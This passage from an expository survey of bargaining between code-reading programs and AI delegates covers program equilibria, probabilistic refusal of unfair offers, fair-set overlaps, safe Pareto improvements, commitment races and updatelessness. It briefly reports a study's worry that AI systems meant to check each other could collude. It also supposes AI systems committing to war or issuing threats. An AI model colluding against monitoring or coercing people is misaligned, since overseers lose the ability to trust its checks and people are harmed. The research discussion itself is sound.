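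In the game with fines, private randomness does no harm. A fine lowers the culprit's payoff by 3, and the other player's retaliation lowers it by another 3, whether or not the two happen at the same time. All three players can cooperate in equilibrium if ε is below 1/6. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games like this one, in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action.

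Better simulation recovers some of the missing equilibria. In a trust game, player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 then either returns 4 and keeps 2, or keeps all 6. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money only if the result is fair. A player 2 who is greedy with a small probability q then gains about 4q dollars and loses about 2q from being caught. If player 1's program runs two simulations and requires both to be fair, the chance of being caught roughly doubles, and player 2 no longer gains by being greedy. This works because player 2's program can be fair without simulating anyone. When both programs have to check each other, extra checks bring back the problem of endless simulation.

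Cooper and colleagues prove that, in the pirates' case, programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot sustain full cooperation without shared randomness, given a mild condition that stops programs from punishing others by never halting. Tennenholtz's copy-checkers can sustain it because they detect any change to the text with certainty, whereas a simulation only samples behaviour. It is still unknown exactly which equilibria simulating programs can reach.

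### Which program to send

Oesterheld's method also works in the demand game. Suppose both players want to divide 100 dollars 60:40. Player 1's program demands 60 outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs player 2's program, and demands 60 if the result is 40 or less and 100 if it is more. Player 2's program does the same with 40 and 60 swapped. The calculation ends, the demands match, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Proof-based programs can also reach this split. If each demands its share once it has a proof that the other will demand the rest, Löb's theorem guarantees that they will agree.

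Neither argument depends on the numbers 60 and 40. Programs written for 90:10 are just as stable, and their random stopping works just as well.

Random stopping removes some of the wasteful deals that copy-checking allows. Suppose two programs of this kind leave w dollars unclaimed, and one player instead sends a program that claims them with a small probability q. That player gains about qw, but is caught and loses their own share with probability (1 − ε)q. The deal survives only if w is at most 1 − ε times the smaller share. At ε = 0.1, the players could still take 35 dollars each and waste 30, but not take 20 each and waste 60. With a shared source of randomness, the second deal becomes possible again. With or without shared randomness, the method allows every efficient division that gives both players something.

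The players therefore face the same bargaining problem when they choose their programs. If player 1's program accepts only a 60:40 split and player 2's accepts only 50:50, each program detects that the other's demand is too high, both demand 100 dollars, and neither player gets anything. A program that ignores differences in wording, such as a stray space in the code, does not resolve this conflict, because the two programs require different splits.

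A more accommodating program might demand whatever the other leaves. Suppose both programs demand 70 dollars with probability 0.1, and otherwise run the other and ask for the rest. Each program's demand then depends on whether its own separate chain of simulations has an odd or even length. Slightly more than a quarter of the time both demand 70 and get nothing, and slightly less than a quarter of the time both demand 30. Together the players earn about 63 dollars on average. Against a one-line program that always demands 90, the accommodating program nearly always demands only 10.

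Oesterheld recognises the difficulty in the interview with Filan. Many games offer several ways to cooperate that divide the gains differently, and it is unclear how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates in a way that slightly favours itself. He suggests punishing the opponent just enough to make the bias unprofitable. Programs could also renegotiate when their first demands clash, or a player could try to publish an inflexible program before the other side does.

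Reading code helps more when the obstacle is private information. The two divisions in Radner's example miss some profitable trades because neither knows the other's number. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies players who can use a variant of Oesterheld's program to commit to reveal what they know on condition that the others do the same. If both divisions revealed their numbers and traded whenever the parts were worth more than they cost, their joint gain would average 0.167 instead of 0.141, though they would still have to agree on a price.

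Programs may also see only part of each other. In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, a program receives a set of probabilities about which program it faces, and whoever designs the setting chooses how informative these are. If the probabilities are uninformative, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged when successful programs spread through a population. Duclaux and colleagues treat this partly as a danger, because AI systems that are meant to check each other might collude. The prisoner's dilemma has only one cooperative outcome, so these experiments do not show how transparency affects the division of a gain.

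### Delegates and other commitments

A program is one way to make a commitment that depends on someone else's. Company bylaws and government constitutions can do the same if others can read them. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved what they called a commitment folk theorem for such devices in general. As Fortnow describes it, their result also covers correlated play, in which the players coordinate their actions through a common lottery. Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover correlated play, which makes a large difference for the two heirs and their painting. If each heir claims the painting independently with probability 1/2, exactly one of them claims it only half the time, whereas a common coin toss lets them ensure that exactly one always does. The wider theorem therefore allows fair and efficient lotteries, as well as lotteries at any other odds.

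Economists had studied simpler delegates long before this. In the essay with the bet on the house price, Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can send an agent whose instructions are hard to change, or one with different incentives. An insurance company's threat to take a small claim to court is more credible than a driver's, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. In the 1980s, work on strategic delegation showed that a firm's owner may gain by paying the manager partly for sales instead of only for profit. Competitors who see the contract expect the manager to produce more, and some of them produce less.

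Delegation can change the division even when the bargaining has a definite answer. In the 100-dollar example, Nash's solution gives the risk-averse player 2 33.3 dollars. If player 2 sends a delegate who cares only about expected dollars, and the delegates reach Nash's solution for their own preferences, player 2 gets 50 dollars.

Player 1 can respond with a better contract. Suppose each delegate cares only about expected dollars and earns only 1 per cent of whatever they win above a threshold. If both thresholds are zero, the delegates divide the money equally. If player 1 raises their delegate's threshold to 40 dollars, that delegate earns nothing on the first 40. Nash's solution then divides the remaining 60 equally, so player 1 gets 70. Each extra dollar on the threshold brings player 1 another 50 cents, until the two thresholds add up to 100.

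Each player therefore wants to set a threshold just below 100 minus the other's. Thresholds of about 60 and 40 are an equilibrium, and so are about 90 and 10, as long as the total is a few cents under 100 so that the delegates gain from a deal. If both players choose 60, no deal would pay both delegates. By setting thresholds, the players turn a bargain with one solution back into the demand game.

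Unlike programs, such contracts cannot be used to punish a player for choosing the wrong contract, because they reward a delegate for the result, whatever contract the other delegate has. Either player could therefore raise a threshold to claim any unclaimed money, which rules out the wasteful deals that copy-checkers can sustain.

Both methods work only if the other side believes that what it sees is final. A player who sets a delegate's threshold at 90 would still prefer 50 to nothing, and could privately promise the delegate a bonus for accepting 50. If player 2 suspects such a promise, the threshold is no longer credible. A published program has the same weakness if its owner can replace it after the other side has read it.

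## Bargaining between agents with different ideas of a fair split

Suppose two players are dividing 100 dollars, and one player's program accepts only a 60:40 split while the other's accepts only 50:50. Both players get nothing, although they disagree about just 10 dollars. Even if neither can persuade the other, they can try to make the disagreement less costly.

Splitting the difference would not work for long, because it rewards exaggerated claims. Suppose player 1 thinks 60 dollars is a fair share for itself, and player 2 thinks player 1 should get 50. If they settle on 55, player 1 would do better to claim that 70 is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory, proposes a principle that avoids this. An agent may accept a deal it considers unfair, but only if the other side also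 gets less than it would have got from the deal the agent considers fair.

In his example, two agents who can read each other's code play a prisoner's dilemma four times. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. An agent who considers 12 each fair should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other 14, because agents who knew it would accept would offer nothing better. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, because the other agent then gains nothing by having a different standard, and both do better than 8.

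### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

In the ultimatum game, the responder can only accept or refuse an offer, so the players can't settle on an intermediate deal. Yudkowsky proposes that the responder refuse unfair offers with some probability. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes this rule from one of his novels, and *Ultimatum Game*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives a formula.

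Suppose the responder thinks 50 of the 100 dollars is fair and the proposer wants to keep s dollars. The responder accepts any offer of 50 or more, and accepts a lower offer with a probability just under 50/s. A proposer who cares only about expected dollars then averages just under s × 50/s = 50 when asking for more than 50, so gains nothing by doing so. The table uses exactly 50/s.

| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
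|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100% | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| $51 | 98.0% | $50 | $48.0 | $2.0 |
| $60 | 83.3% | $50 | $33.3 | $16.7 |
| $70 | 71.4% | $50 | $21.4 | $28.6 |
| $90 | 55.6% | $50 | $5.6 | $44.4 |

Compared with an even split, the responder bears the whole loss. When offered 40 dollars, the responder averages 33.3 dollars, less than it would get by accepting. The refusals benefit the responder only if they lead proposers to offer more in the first place.

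Disagreements about fairness block far fewer deals under this rule than under a fixed minimum. A responder who always refused less than 50 would get nothing from a proposer who thought 49 was a fair offer, whereas under this rule the two agree 98 per cent of the time. The rule also works when the players follow different theories of bargaining. In the earlier 100-dollar example, suppose player 1 follows Nash and proposes to keep 66.7 dollars, while player 2 follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and thinks player 1 should keep 61.8. Player 2 accepts with probability 61.8/66.7, or 93 per cent, so their disagreement costs them about 7 dollars on average.

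If player 2 makes the proposal instead, player 1 has to allow for player 2's dislike of risk. Player 2 wants to keep 38.2 dollars, but player 1 thinks 33.3 is fair. If player 2 cared only about the average number of dollars, player 1 could remove the gain from the higher demand by accepting it 87 per cent of the time. But a possible refusal bothers player 2 more than it would bother player 1, so accepting 93 per cent of the time is enough (√33.3/√38.2, the ratio in player 2's utility). These ratios do not depend on the scale of anyone's utility, but player 1 has to know player 2's attitude to risk. A player 2 who only pretended to dislike risk would average 35.7 dollars, more than player 1 considers fair.

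Some loss of efficiency may be unavoidable. According to Arbital, Stuart Armstrong had already proved that every efficient bargaining solution gives players a reason to lie about their utilities. Yudkowsky offered his rule as a way to lose as little efficiency as possible.

The rule requires commitment, because a responder who already has an offer of 40 dollars does better by accepting it. Arbital's article appeals to logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent takes into account that others may have predicted its decision, and keeps to the best policy even after seeing the offer. The article says nobody has formally derived the rule from such a theory. A responder could also commit through a program that the other side can read, or through a reputation. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told the boss in advance the chance of staying after each possible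 performance rating, from 100 per cent for the best to 50 per cent for the worst. After receiving an average rating, which meant a 90 per cent chance of staying, the employee rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss never saw the roll, so the commitment depended entirely on the employee's honesty.

The rule also does not establish that 50 dollars is fair. A responder who claimed 90 dollars as a fair share could accept an offer of 50 with a probability just under 10/50, and a proposer who took this policy as given would do best to offer 90. Arbital's reply is that the proposer should not take it as given. Against someone who accepts only 90, the proposer could offer 90 half the time and 10 otherwise, so the greedy responder would average 45, less than an even split. But which of the two is greedy depends on the standard of fairness they started with, and, as a reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*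 objects, whoever commits first still has the advantage.

How often a responder should refuse a low offer also depends on how other responders behave. If a responder accepts offers of 30 dollars 70 per cent of the time, the proposer averages 49 dollars. Arbital points out that if more than one responder in 14 accepts such offers 90 per cent of the time, the proposer averages more than 50 dollars and should offer 30 to everyone. The other responders must then refuse more often, so agents who honestly disagree about what is fair lose more money.

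People seem to refuse very unfair offers more often than the rule requires. In an experiment that Arbital cites without naming, people accepted offers of 4 dollars out of 10 in 79 per cent of cases, close to the rule's 83 per cent, but accepted 3 dollars in only 45 per cent, when the rule would have them accept in 71 per cent. People who scored well on a reasoning test accepted 4 dollars 92 per cent of the time, so proposers who faced them earned more by offering 4 than by offering 5.

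### Looking for an overlap

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, Armstrong suggested a less wasteful method, which gives each player what the other thinks that player should get. If player 1 believes in 60:40 and player 2 in 50:50, player 1 gets 50 dollars and player 2 gets 40. Together they lose only 10 dollars, and neither can gain by claiming more. But neither loses anything by exaggerating. If player 1 claimed 90, player 1 would still get 50, and player 2 would get only 10. Other readers worried about agents who would do this out of spite or by accident. Under Yudkowsky's principle, each extra claim reduces the claimant's own payoff, at least slightly.

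Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, turns this idea into a general procedure.

1. Each player states a "fair set", which contains the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. The player may be quite happy to exploit others.
2. The procedure finds the outcomes that belong to every player's fair set.
3. From this overlap it picks an outcome that is efficient compared with the others there.

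His examples use a prisoner's dilemma in which player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the expected payoffs are u1 = 2q − p and u2 = 2p − q. If each player objects only to getting less than the other, the overlap contains every outcome with p = q. Of these, only full cooperation is efficient, and it gives each player a payoff of 1.

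Now suppose each player thinks it is fair to cooperate 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates. Each therefore claims a payoff of 1.1 and would allow the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, they insist that the other's payoff drop below 0.8 by at least 0.1 for each unit of their own shortfall. Player 1's fair set is then u2 ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u1), and player 2's is the same with the players swapped.

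On a graph of the two payoffs, the overlap is a kite with one corner at (0, 0), where both players always defect. At the opposite corner, both conditions hold with equality. Setting u1 = u2 = u gives 0.9u = 0.69, so each player gets 0.767 and cooperates about 77 per cent of the time. No other point in the kite gives either player more. Because their claims are incompatible, each player gets 0.233 less than under full cooperation, but still much more than from mutual defection. Armstrong's method would have given them 0.8 each, so the penalty for exaggeration lowers each player's payoff by 0.033.

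That penalty is enough to discourage a greedier claim. If player 1 claimed the right to cooperate only 80 per cent of the time, with the same penalty of 0.1, player 1's payoff would fall from 0.767 to 0.745. Player 2's would fall to 0.555, so player 2 would still lose about ten times as much as player 1.

However, player 1 could do better still by adopting player 2's standard, since they would then settle at 0.8 for player 1 and 1.1 for player 2. Each fair set therefore works like a demand in the demand game, because once one player's set is fixed, the other player's best reply is to accept it. A player who wants more than 0.8 has to hope the other side will give in first. The procedure doesn't determine which standard the players should hold, but it means they lose about a quarter of their payoff in a mismatch instead of all of it.

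A set of outcomes can serve as a player's fair set only if the player always has a response that avoids being exploited, whatever the others do. In the demand game, "I must get at least 50 dollars" does not meet this condition, because a player cannot guarantee 50 dollars against an opponent who demands 100. "The other player must not get more than 50" does meet it, because a player can always demand 100 and leave the other with nothing.

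These acceptable responses must also vary continuously. Suppose player 1 cooperates if player 2 cooperates at least half the time and otherwise defects, while player 2 does the opposite of whatever player 1 mostly does. Their fair sets have no point in common. Garrabrant's condition requires each player to accept every intermediate response at the point where they would switch, so the sets meet where both cooperate half the time. Formally, the set of acceptable responses must be non-empty and convex in every situation, and a response that is acceptable in situations arbitrarily close to a given one must be acceptable there too. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees an overlap, which always contains an efficient point.

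The procedure assumes a mechanism that can find the overlap and choose from it. Garrabrant has in mind a version of the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced it in *Reflective Oracles* so that game theory could treat players as ordinary parts of their environment. Often several sets of answers are consistent with the programs' code, and Garrabrant's "cooperative oracle" gives a set that is efficient for the players. *Distributed Cooperation* says that a procedure for finding such an equilibrium exists, but bargainers would still have to agree to use it.

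If the overlap contains several efficient points, the procedure picks one arbitrarily. In Garrabrant's last example, player 1 objects only to getting less than player 2, while player 2 considers any outcome fair if player 2 cooperates in it. The overlap contains every outcome in which player 2 always cooperates, whatever player 1 does, and all of these are efficient. The payoffs range from 1 each to 2 for player 1 and −1 for player 2. The original indeterminacy therefore returns when players accept a wide range of outcomes as fair, while players with stricter standards avoid it by giving up some of the available payoff.

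Efficiency can also stop ruling out bad outcomes when more players have a stake in the result. A follow-up to *Cooperative Oracles* adds a third player who can do nothing but whose payoff is −u1 − u2. Any change that helps the first two players hurts the third, so every outcome is efficient. Even when the first two object only to unequal payoffs, the procedure may now choose an outcome in which both always defect. The follow-up revises the definition of efficiency to account for such powerless players.

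### Renegotiating after a clash

Other proposals do without a standard of fairness. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider players who send delegates and have no idea how the delegates will play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how players delegate that leaves no player worse off, however the original game would have been played. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery that gives each country the same chance of winning the territory as the war would have. Both countries would then avoid the damage of a war.

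*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) applies this idea to programs that can read each other. In its example, two people must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives 1 each. If their programs choose different slots, both get 0. Each player may think the other is likely to give way, and so submit a program that always chooses their own favourite slot. Both then get 0, although each did what was best given their beliefs. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, because the beliefs may be wrong.

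A renegotiation program contains an ordinary "default" program and follows four steps.

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, it proposes an outcome that leaves neither player worse off.
4. If both programs propose the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what the defaults would have done.

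If others never punish a player for being willing to renegotiate, adding these steps to a default does not lower the player's payoff and may raise it. But the players can still disagree about the replacement. Player 1's program might propose slot 3 while player 2's proposes a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which gives each player 2 on average. The proposals do not match, so both players get 0 again.

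DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list several acceptable outcomes. Player 1 lists the payoffs it hopes for, (3, 1). It can also safely add (1, 1), because player 2 gets 1 either way and so has no new reason to hold out against (3, 1). The same is true of every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. Player 2 adds the corresponding outcomes with the roles reversed. Both lists then include (1, 1), so if they share no other outcome, the players meet in slot 3.

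Player 1 has a reason not to add (2, 2) as well, because player 2 could then remove (3, 1) from their own list and get 2 instead of 1. As in Yudkowsky's principle, player 1 will accept a worse deal only if the other side gains nothing by forcing it.

Each list can depend on the other player's list. Otherwise, adding (1, 1) could help against one opponent but replace a better deal that the player would have reached with a different opponent. The programs also need a shared rule for choosing from the outcomes on both lists. Under this rule, adding outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the current choice must not make either player worse off.

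The guarantee also depends on what the players believe and how they break ties.

- They are certain that a program which does not renegotiate will treat a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default.
- They are certain that if they add only fallback outcomes like (1, 1), the other side will make no change to its own list except to add some of the same outcomes.
- If a longer list is worth as much to them as a shorter one, they choose the longer one.

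Under these assumptions, each player gets at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. The efficient outcomes in the meeting game are (3, 1), (1, 3) and lotteries between them, so each player is guaranteed at least 1. In 1991 Matthew Rabin derived the same minimum for players who talk before a game and know each other's strategies, but his guarantee failed when players could be mistaken. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, players can be wrong about almost everything except how others respond to renegotiation.

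The guarantee cannot be improved in general. In a 2024 preprint, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players may get no more than this minimum even if they can renegotiate repeatedly. A player who is confident enough that the other will give way does best to hold out for 3, but if both players do this, they get 1 each instead of the 2 each that a coin toss would have given them.

When two players divide 100 dollars, the guarantee gives them no more than they would get without a deal. Giving everything to player 1 is efficient, so player 2's lowest efficient payoff is zero, the same as with no deal. The guarantee helps only when a clash is worse than complete surrender. Suppose a failed negotiation also led to a lawsuit that cost each player 20 dollars. Renegotiation could spare them the lawsuit, but it would not guarantee either player any of the 100 dollars. Avoiding the fight may matter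 more than the split in a war or a long strike, where the fight destroys far more than the parties were arguing about.

### What protection does to the first demands

A safe Pareto improvement helps everyone if demands stay the same, but players who expect its protection may demand more. In the meeting game, suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will insist on slot 2 with probability 0.8 and choose slot 1 with probability 0.2. Without renegotiation, insisting on slot 1 is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to player 1 and giving way is worth 0.8, so player 1 gives way. If every clash ends in slot 3, insisting is worth 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and giving way is worth 1, so player 1 insists.

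If player 2 insists, the outcome changes from (1, 3) to (1, 1), so player 2 loses 2 and player 1 gains nothing. With the guarantee in place, insisting is better for player 1 unless player 2 is certain to insist.

Protection can still help players who would otherwise clash often. Without it, the meeting game has an equilibrium in which each player insists three-quarters of the time and averages 0.75. With it, both always insist and get 1 each. But protection hurts a player whose opponent would otherwise have given way.

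*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues work, recognises this problem and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It says players can be expected to join such a scheme only if joining does not encourage the other side to demand more, and it considers two versions of this condition. The weaker version is that a player's demands must not depend on whether the other side takes part. Renegotiation programs can meet it, because their defaults can make the same demand in either case and the other side can read them. The stricter version is that the demands must not depend on whether the player expected the other side to take part. The agenda leaves open whether the stricter version is necessary. That version would be hard to check, because player 2 can read the program player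 1 submitted but not the one player 1 would have submitted without any prospect of renegotiation.

The agenda also raises the possibility that players will be punished for renegotiating. Someone who stays out of the scheme might bargain harder against those who have joined. Even among those who join, a player who can always fall back on (1, 1) has little to lose by making a more aggressive list. The agenda suggests offering the fallback only on certain conditions, but does not show that the proof would still work.

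All of this assumes that players can read each other's programs exactly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that players can verify afterwards, which might suit people and organisations better.

In a discussion of the agenda, one reader argued that capable agents would not need any of this, because a policy like Yudkowsky's already makes threatening them pointless. The reply was that a policy deters only those who expected it when they made their commitments. If player 2 had guessed that player 1 would give way, and had already committed to slot 2, player 1's firmness would come too late to deter player 2.

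## Choosing when to stop thinking and commit

If a firm policy deters only those who have not yet committed, each player has a reason to commit early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them "cowards" because they give in to any threat they believe, and "bullies" because they make any threat they expect to work. Whoever commits first can dictate terms to such an agent once it learns of the commitment. Each agent therefore wants to commit before learning more, and these hasty commitments can be incompatible.

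### The race in a game of Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. Suppose a driver who swerves loses 20 whatever the other does. A driver who goes straight gains 10 if the other swerves, but if both go straight, they crash and each loses 100. A driver who sees the other throw their steering wheel out of the window does best to swerve, so the first to throw theirs out wins.

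Now suppose each driver thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other has already thrown out their wheel. Throwing out one's own wheel is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. Waiting to look is safer, but it lets the other driver commit first, which forces the one who waited to swerve and lose 20. Both drivers therefore throw out their wheels, and each loses 100. The same reasoning holds whenever each driver puts the chance below 3/11, or about 27 per cent.

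Free information can make a rational driver worse off on average here, which it normally cannot do. The other driver commits only because they expect the commitment to be noticed, and they would gain nothing by throwing out their steering wheel in front of a driver they knew was blindfolded.

The same thing can happen when players disagree about fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide, after a little thought, to punish anyone who demands too much. One uses Nash's solution to judge what is too much, and the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Years later they meet and are locked into a war. The two solutions differ by only about 5 dollars in the earlier 100-dollar example.

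One objection is that capable agents would anticipate this problem. Kokotajlo replies that they would want to think for longer, but the pressure to commit would make them decide sooner than they should. He does not claim to be certain that the problem is serious. People are partly protected because they cannot bind themselves at will. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't carry out the threat. A program that can rewrite its own code might be able to carry out such a threat.

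### Who has reasoned about whom

The "first" driver to commit in this race is the one whose decision the other driver's depends on, and not the reverse, even if the other driver acts earlier. Suppose driver B programs a car on Monday and driver A programs one on Friday. On Monday B works out that A's car will go straight, and so sets B's own car to swerve. A therefore commits first and wins, despite acting four days later.

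An agent can therefore put itself at a disadvantage just by thinking. Even a rough guess about the other side's incentives is a crude simulation of how that side will act, and an agent that acts on the guess has let the other side influence it. A fixed limit on mutual simulation would end the calculation, but each player would still want the other to adapt.

### Acting on an earlier view

An agent could resist this influence by not letting what it learns change its policy. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. It follows the policy that looked best under the probabilities it assigned to the facts before learning them.

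The usual illustration is a bet called counterfactual mugging. A stranger who can predict the agent's behaviour tosses a fair coin. After heads, he asks the agent for 100 dollars. After tails, he pays the agent 1,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid him after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent has nothing to gain by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 450 dollars, so an updateless agent pays. Likewise, an updateless driver who decided at the start to go straight will do so even after seeing the other driver's steering wheel on the road.

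The stranger could replace the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that has not calculated the digit may think both answers equally likely, and the policy of paying is again worth 450 dollars. An ideal agent would already know the digit, so it is never in this position.

Only a bounded agent has a history of calculation, so only it has to choose which point in that history to act from. For observations, there is at least a natural starting point, before the agent has observed anything. Calculation has no such point, because an agent that has calculated nothing cannot compare policies. If the agent acts from an early point, its policy will be crude, but by a later one it will already have worked out things that others can use against it.

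An agent that never moves the point can find this expensive. In a case from *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, the stranger comes back a week later with the same request about the same toss. Judged by the agent's starting probabilities, the second payment is as good a bet as the first. If the stranger came every week, the agent would pay 5,200 dollars in a year over a coin it knew had landed heads.

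One compromise is to let the commitment point move slowly. At each moment, the agent follows the policy that looked best when it had done, say, a tenth as much calculation. It would then keep paying for a while after learning the result and eventually stop. A longer lag gives more protection but worse policies, and someone has to choose how long it should be.

### The problem moves into the starting beliefs

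Updatelessness does not end the race, because the policy that looks best before learning anything depends on the agent's initial beliefs. In Chicken, a driver who initially thinks the other is 20 per cent likely to go straight regardless should commit to going straight, which is worth −12 on average. At 30 per cent, that commitment is worth −23, so the driver should swerve. Two drivers who both start at 20 per cent will crash. Each could have discovered that the other was reasoning the same way, but each had decided in advance not to act on such discoveries.

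A driver might instead plan to go straight unless the other driver has committed to doing so. This avoids a crash, but if an opponent predicts the plan, they will commit. The risk again depends on how many such opponents the driver expected at the start.

An agent cannot safely put off commitment by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can influence it through those facts. Otherwise, the agent has fixed its policy in advance.

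Defenders of updatelessness say that an updateless agent need not be afraid to think, because it can learn whatever it likes and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. This is correct, but the earlier self still had to judge which reactions were safe, and two agents with different starting beliefs may judge differently. An open-minded version of the theory lets an agent revise its starting beliefs when it meets a possibility it had never considered. That should prevent some foolish commitments, but not those the agent has already made irrevocable.

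Another suggestion is that the agent ignore its observations, as an updateless agent does, but act on everything it calculates. The agent then never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it gives up only unusual bets such as the one about pi. However, anyone who does not follow the same rule can easily exploit it. Once it calculates that an opponent will insist on 90 dollars, it settles for 10. Observation and calculation are also hard to separate, since an agent can read the result of a calculation off a screen.

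More intelligent agents may find better ways to coordinate, but their opponents may be more intelligent too. Making a Go program stronger helps it beat people, but not copies of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that never adapts would do better over time than one that always does. The first risks disastrous clashes, while the second may gradually give away most of what it has.

### Trying to slow the race

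Yudkowsky's rule of sometimes refusing unfair offers would remove the reward for committing first. Suppose one driver thinks it fair to toss a coin for who swerves, which gives each an average of −5. If the other driver has committed to going straight, the first driver can go straight too with a probability just above 15/110, or 13.6 per cent. The committed driver then averages slightly less than −5, which is worse than accepting the coin toss. The first driver also does worse, averaging about −31 instead of the −20 from always swerving. As in the ultimatum game, the rule deters only drivers who expect the other to follow it.

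Players could also commit to a bargaining procedure and leave the outcome open. A driver might commit to the coin toss if the other does the same, and otherwise to going straight. Programs that read each other's code can make such conditional commitments. A player needs to know less to choose a sensible procedure than to choose a sensible demand, because the procedure can take account of facts learned later.

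But procedures also favour some players over others. In the 100-dollar example, player 1 does better under Nash's rule than under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so a player 1 who can foresee this has a reason to commit to Nash's rule first. Players can agree most easily before anyone can tell whom a procedure favours, but that is also when they know least about whether it is any good. They could therefore put off choosing a procedure and commit early only to something like a safe Pareto improvement, which makes a clash less harmful without settling how to divide the gain.

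A third approach is to keep learning about everything except what exploitative opponents might do, at least until the agent has adopted a good policy for dealing with them. This works as long as opponents know about the agent's ignorance, because they then gain nothing by committing, as with the blindfolded driver. The approach is difficult to carry out because the agent must recognise a dangerous line of thought before following it, and it can already infer a good deal about what others will do from elementary game theory. The agent must also be firmly committed to its policy by the time it looks, or it will find the commitments that others have made in the meantime and give way to them.

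*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from 2025, applies a similar idea to threats from a superintelligent AI. A civilisation would bind itself to resist threats before simulating any such AI, so the AI would find that threatening it was pointless. By the post's own account, this is incomplete because it does not deal with commitment races. The AI could have bound itself to carry out its threats before it learned anything about the civilisation.

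### Commitments that players can take back

The boomerang protocol is a proposal for letting players withdraw commitments that turn out to clash. Players register their commitments with a system that everyone trusts to record the time, such as a public ledger. The basic version has three rules.

1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, say one minute, and then freezes.
2. Before the freeze, the player submits a final decision to keep or cancel the commitment. The decision is encrypted, and the player reveals it after the freeze. Anyone who learns it early can cancel the commitment, so a player cannot safely prove in advance that a commitment is firm.
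3. A player's decision may depend on another player's only if the other's commitment freezes first.

Suppose Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob does the same because he has not yet heard about her commitment. Within the minute, Bob submits the decision "cancel if Alice keeps hers". He then loses 20 instead of 100 if she keeps her commitment, and gains 10 if she cancels it. Whatever Alice does, this is at least as good for Bob as keeping or cancelling outright. Alice's commitment freezes first, so she cannot make her decision depend on his. If she expects him to choose sensibly, she keeps her commitment, and Bob swerves.

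Bob could still keep his commitment outright, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness, and then they would crash. But he now has a safe alternative, and players would naturally expect whoever came second to take it.

A further rule lets the players improve on this result by allowing Alice to make her decision depend on a commitment Bob makes later. Bob then proposes that they both stop and that he publicly declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. Alice gets 11 instead of 10, and Bob gets −1 instead of −20, so Bob receives 19 of the joint gain of 20. Alice could refuse and hold out for more until time ran out. The protocol prevents the crash but doesn't determine how the players should divide the new gain.

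The system also gives Alice her advantage just for being a second faster. It works only if firm commitments are harder to make outside the system, since otherwise players would commit there instead. Alice might also get around the rules by announcing her decision and paying a reliable third party to encrypt and submit it. The greatest limitation is that the system orders commitments by clock time. An agent that settled its policy years earlier, by predicting what others would do, is already committed when it arrives.

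### When backing down has a price

Economists have studied commitments that can fail or that players can break. In one model, each negotiator can attempt a binding commitment at a small cost, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. If q is less than 1, repeatedly eliminating strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the other side does leaves only one outcome. The prediction is therefore unique, but it includes conflict with probability q², which is 81 per cent at q = 0.9.

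Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, gets a more favourable result by letting players back down if they accept a penalty. Each round has up to three steps.

1. Both players make their demands, as in the demand game.
2. If the demands are incompatible, each player sees the other's demand and either sticks or accepts what it leaves. A player who concedes pays a cost that rises with the amount conceded.
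3. If both stick, they start again in the next round, when any agreement is worth less.

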